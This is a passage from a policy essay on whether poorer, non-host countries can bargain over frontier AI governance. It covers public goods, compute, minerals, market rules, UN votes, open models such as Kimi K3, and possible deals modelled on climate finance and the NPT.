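| Research on making models safe | best single effort | nobody else, if one host does it well |
| Testing a model | best single effort | speakers of languages the testers don't know |
| Limits on training powerful models | weakest link among those able to train them | other hosts |
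| Tracking advanced chips | weakest link among trading countries | ports and resale markets |
| Securing computers against attack | total effort | everyone, but large economies most |
| Catching criminals who use AI | weakest link | any country where they might hide |

If a laboratory in London finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users and publishes it, a developer in Shenzhen can use it the next day. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint project for this kind of work and predicts that a few actors already worried about AI, such as the American and British governments and the leading laboratories, would have to start it. The project would not need help from a poorer country such as Malawi, even though Malawi would gain as much as anyone.

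Blomquist and colleagues explain why even this research may get too little money. A company bears the full cost of its safety work but can't capture all the benefit, so it does less than would be best for everyone. This problem can be overcome if there is what economists call a "privileged group", a state or set of states that gains enough from a public good to pay for it whatever others do. The United States could be such a group for AI safety. Other countries would then get some protection for free, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that a great power acting alone may set standards that mainly serve its own interests.

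They also note that some safety research makes models more capable, which gives a host a reason to keep the results secret. A secret technique protects people only where its owner uses it, so it is no longer a public good.

A limit on training is different, because one developer that ignores it can undo everyone else's restraint. Abungu and colleagues open their paper with a warning from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". But this gives a veto only to countries where a frontier model could be trained, which excludes most poorer ones. Albania can't train such a model, so its laws on training would matter only if someone built a very large computing centre there. The United States therefore needs China's cooperation far more than Albania's.

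Climate gives every large emitter some bargaining power. Most of the bargaining power over frontier training belongs to the hosts themselves.

### What can non-host countries withhold?

Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether dangerous AI gets built, because developers might train models on computers there, hire workers there to rate models' answers, or release models that people there could modify. They add that developing countries have often shaped international rules.

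Their argument about computers depends on where companies build computing clusters. They point to 18 supercomputers that India had built under a national programme, but commercial clusters have since grown far larger than most publicly owned machines. Woodward and Rogoyski say in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

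Poorer countries can still bargain with land and cheap electricity, because American grids can't connect new data centres as fast as companies want. A government has little leverage while a company is choosing a site, since the company can go to a neighbouring country. Once the company has spent billions on a building it can't move, the government can ask for more. But the chips go out of date within a few years, and the United States can refuse to let the company send new ones. A country that won a large training centre would also become a host country, so other governments could fairly ask it to admit inspectors and pay a larger share of safety costs.

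Minerals give poorer countries less bargaining power over AI than they seem to. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and Indonesia most of its nickel. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies built smelters there. But these metals mainly go into batteries and steel, so a government that withheld them to get money for AI safety would hurt carmakers long before it hurt chipmakers such as Nvidia.

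Developers can also replace much of the labour. If Kenya required better pay for people who rate chatbot answers, a company could move the work to another country or have another model do more of it. Data in Kinyarwanda is harder to replace, but a developer with few paying customers in Rwanda may do without it.

### Rules for selling models

A country can also refuse to let companies sell unsafe models to its people. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample, but these are not yet binding.

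The EU is the best test of whether a large market can change what developers do. Its 2018 data protection law had effects worldwide because companies rebuilt their systems to comply and had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this will happen again with AI. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and write longer safety documents for Europe, and then Kenyans gain nothing from European rules. But if the rules require changes to the model itself, keeping separate versions may be too expensive, and Kenyans get the safer one too.

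Schwab and colleagues also discuss a sceptic, the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without frontier developers can't constrain those developers through domestic law, and that the EU's AI law has faltered because of delays and fragile enforcement. He thinks these countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. That is sensible advice for Barbados, but it is less convincing for a coalition the size of the EU, whose market frontier developers would be reluctant to leave.

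A country with a small market may not even find anyone to negotiate with. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) points out that when a model's documents are in one country, its training is in a second and the people it affects are in a third, everyone involved can truthfully say that the duty belongs to someone else.

Even a very large market may not sway a host government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic's foreign customers were together worth a great deal to it, but they could not stop the order.

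In climate finance, poor countries can withhold cooperation and rich countries can withhold money, but with AI a host country can also withhold the technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's 2023 summary that those best placed to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest are the worst placed, and lists the shift of power from governments to companies among his reasons. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) similarly says that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including when to release a model. Consensus at the UN gives a small country no say in those firms' decisions.

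### Votes and legitimacy

Developing countries have a majority in the UN General Assembly and used it to approve the scientific panel on AI over American opposition. The vote got them an independent source of evidence, but their majority can't make the United States open its laboratories or pay.

Abungu and colleagues think a group of countries also gains influence from the story it tells, and they give two precedents. Developing countries argued for years that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and this argument affected the climate treaties. Developing countries also argued that public health should come before drug patents, and in 2001 trade ministers in Doha accepted much of that case.

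Abungu and colleagues then ask what would happen if poorer countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. These countries might oppose limits on AI as a new way to keep them poor. Hosts that want to slow down could still do so, since they own the models. They would need wider support mainly for rules that other countries have to enforce, such as a register of chips.

Hosts can also negotiate in another forum. According to Schwab and colleagues, 11 non-member countries took part when the Council of Europe drew up its treaty on AI, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. Okolo and Raji (2026) describe this kind of exclusion in detail in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, and see more promise in national and regional strategies. By July 2025, 13 African countries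 had published a strategy or a draft policy. The African Union has a non-binding continental strategy.

Later work has neither refuted Abungu and colleagues' case nor added much to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites their paper and leaves the Global South's bargaining power as a question for further research. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries without frontier developers can't by themselves write binding treaties for the laboratories, but can build the testing and reporting systems that such treaties need.

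### Do open models change this?

The best argument that poorer countries matter is based on open models and AI-enabled attacks. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large model that it planned to let anyone download. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

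The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get those results. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. In 41 other tests, it never took full control of the target program, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that carrying out a complete attack on a weakly defended network no longer requires one of a few closed models.

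A criminal who downloads such a model doesn't need permission from Washington or Beijing, and can work from any country. If a clinic in Malawi leaves its computers unprotected, the criminal can take them over and use them to attack a bank in Ohio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that preventing AI-enabled attacks requires countries to cooperate on rules and enforcement. By this argument, host countries need every other country to have decent security, and should help those that can't afford it.

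The argument is right, but it gives Malawi less power than it seems to. Attackers can choose from millions of badly protected computers, many of them in rich countries. If Malawi secured all of its own, the bank in Ohio would be only slightly safer. Computer security is therefore closer to climate, where the total matters and a small country's part is small. (Malawi itself would be much safer, which is a good reason to help, but a different one.)

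Criminal enforcement does depend on the country where it is weakest. A gang needs only one country where the police leave it alone, so an American investigator may have to rely on a small police force in a country that gets little help from anyone. Similarly, chip smugglers who can't go through one port will look for another, so host countries need customs officers in each likely transit country to keep honest records.

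Poorer countries also can't turn every need into a threat. Malawi can't credibly threaten to leave its hospitals open to hackers unless the United States pays, because its own patients would suffer first, but it can truthfully say that it has no money for a response team and would create one if someone paid. Such a request works when both sides gain, though it won't bring in much more than the team costs.

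### What a bargain could contain

Most non-host countries would struggle to negotiate an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could not build a frontier model today, so promising not to build one would give them very little bargaining power. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The promise not to build weapons carried weight in 1968 because countries such as Sweden and West Germany could have built a bomb.

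Poorer countries can offer useful services instead. A non-host country could record chip shipments, answer foreign police requests quickly, report AI incidents and supply native speakers to test models. In return, it could ask host countries to cover the full cost and guarantee access to defensive tools. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating such access guarantees, along with shared regional computing and open models as a fallback. Hosts could get only some of these services elsewhere, but they don't need much of any of them, so the payments would be small compared with climate finance.

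Rivalry between China and the United States could improve the terms for poorer countries. China offers training and open models, the United States offers export packages, and both want other countries to build on their technology. A government that can switch suppliers can ask each for better safety testing in its own languages. It loses that bargaining power if it builds everything on one company's system. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries, partly as credits for using Anthropic's models. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* welcomes the ambition but warns that many public services could depend on a single commercial model after the subsidy fades.

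Governments could protect themselves fairly cheaply by writing public contracts that let them move their data and test questions to another model. If several African governments also required the same safety test before buying, a developer could sell to all of them after passing it once, and would find that test harder to refuse than separate demands from each ministry.
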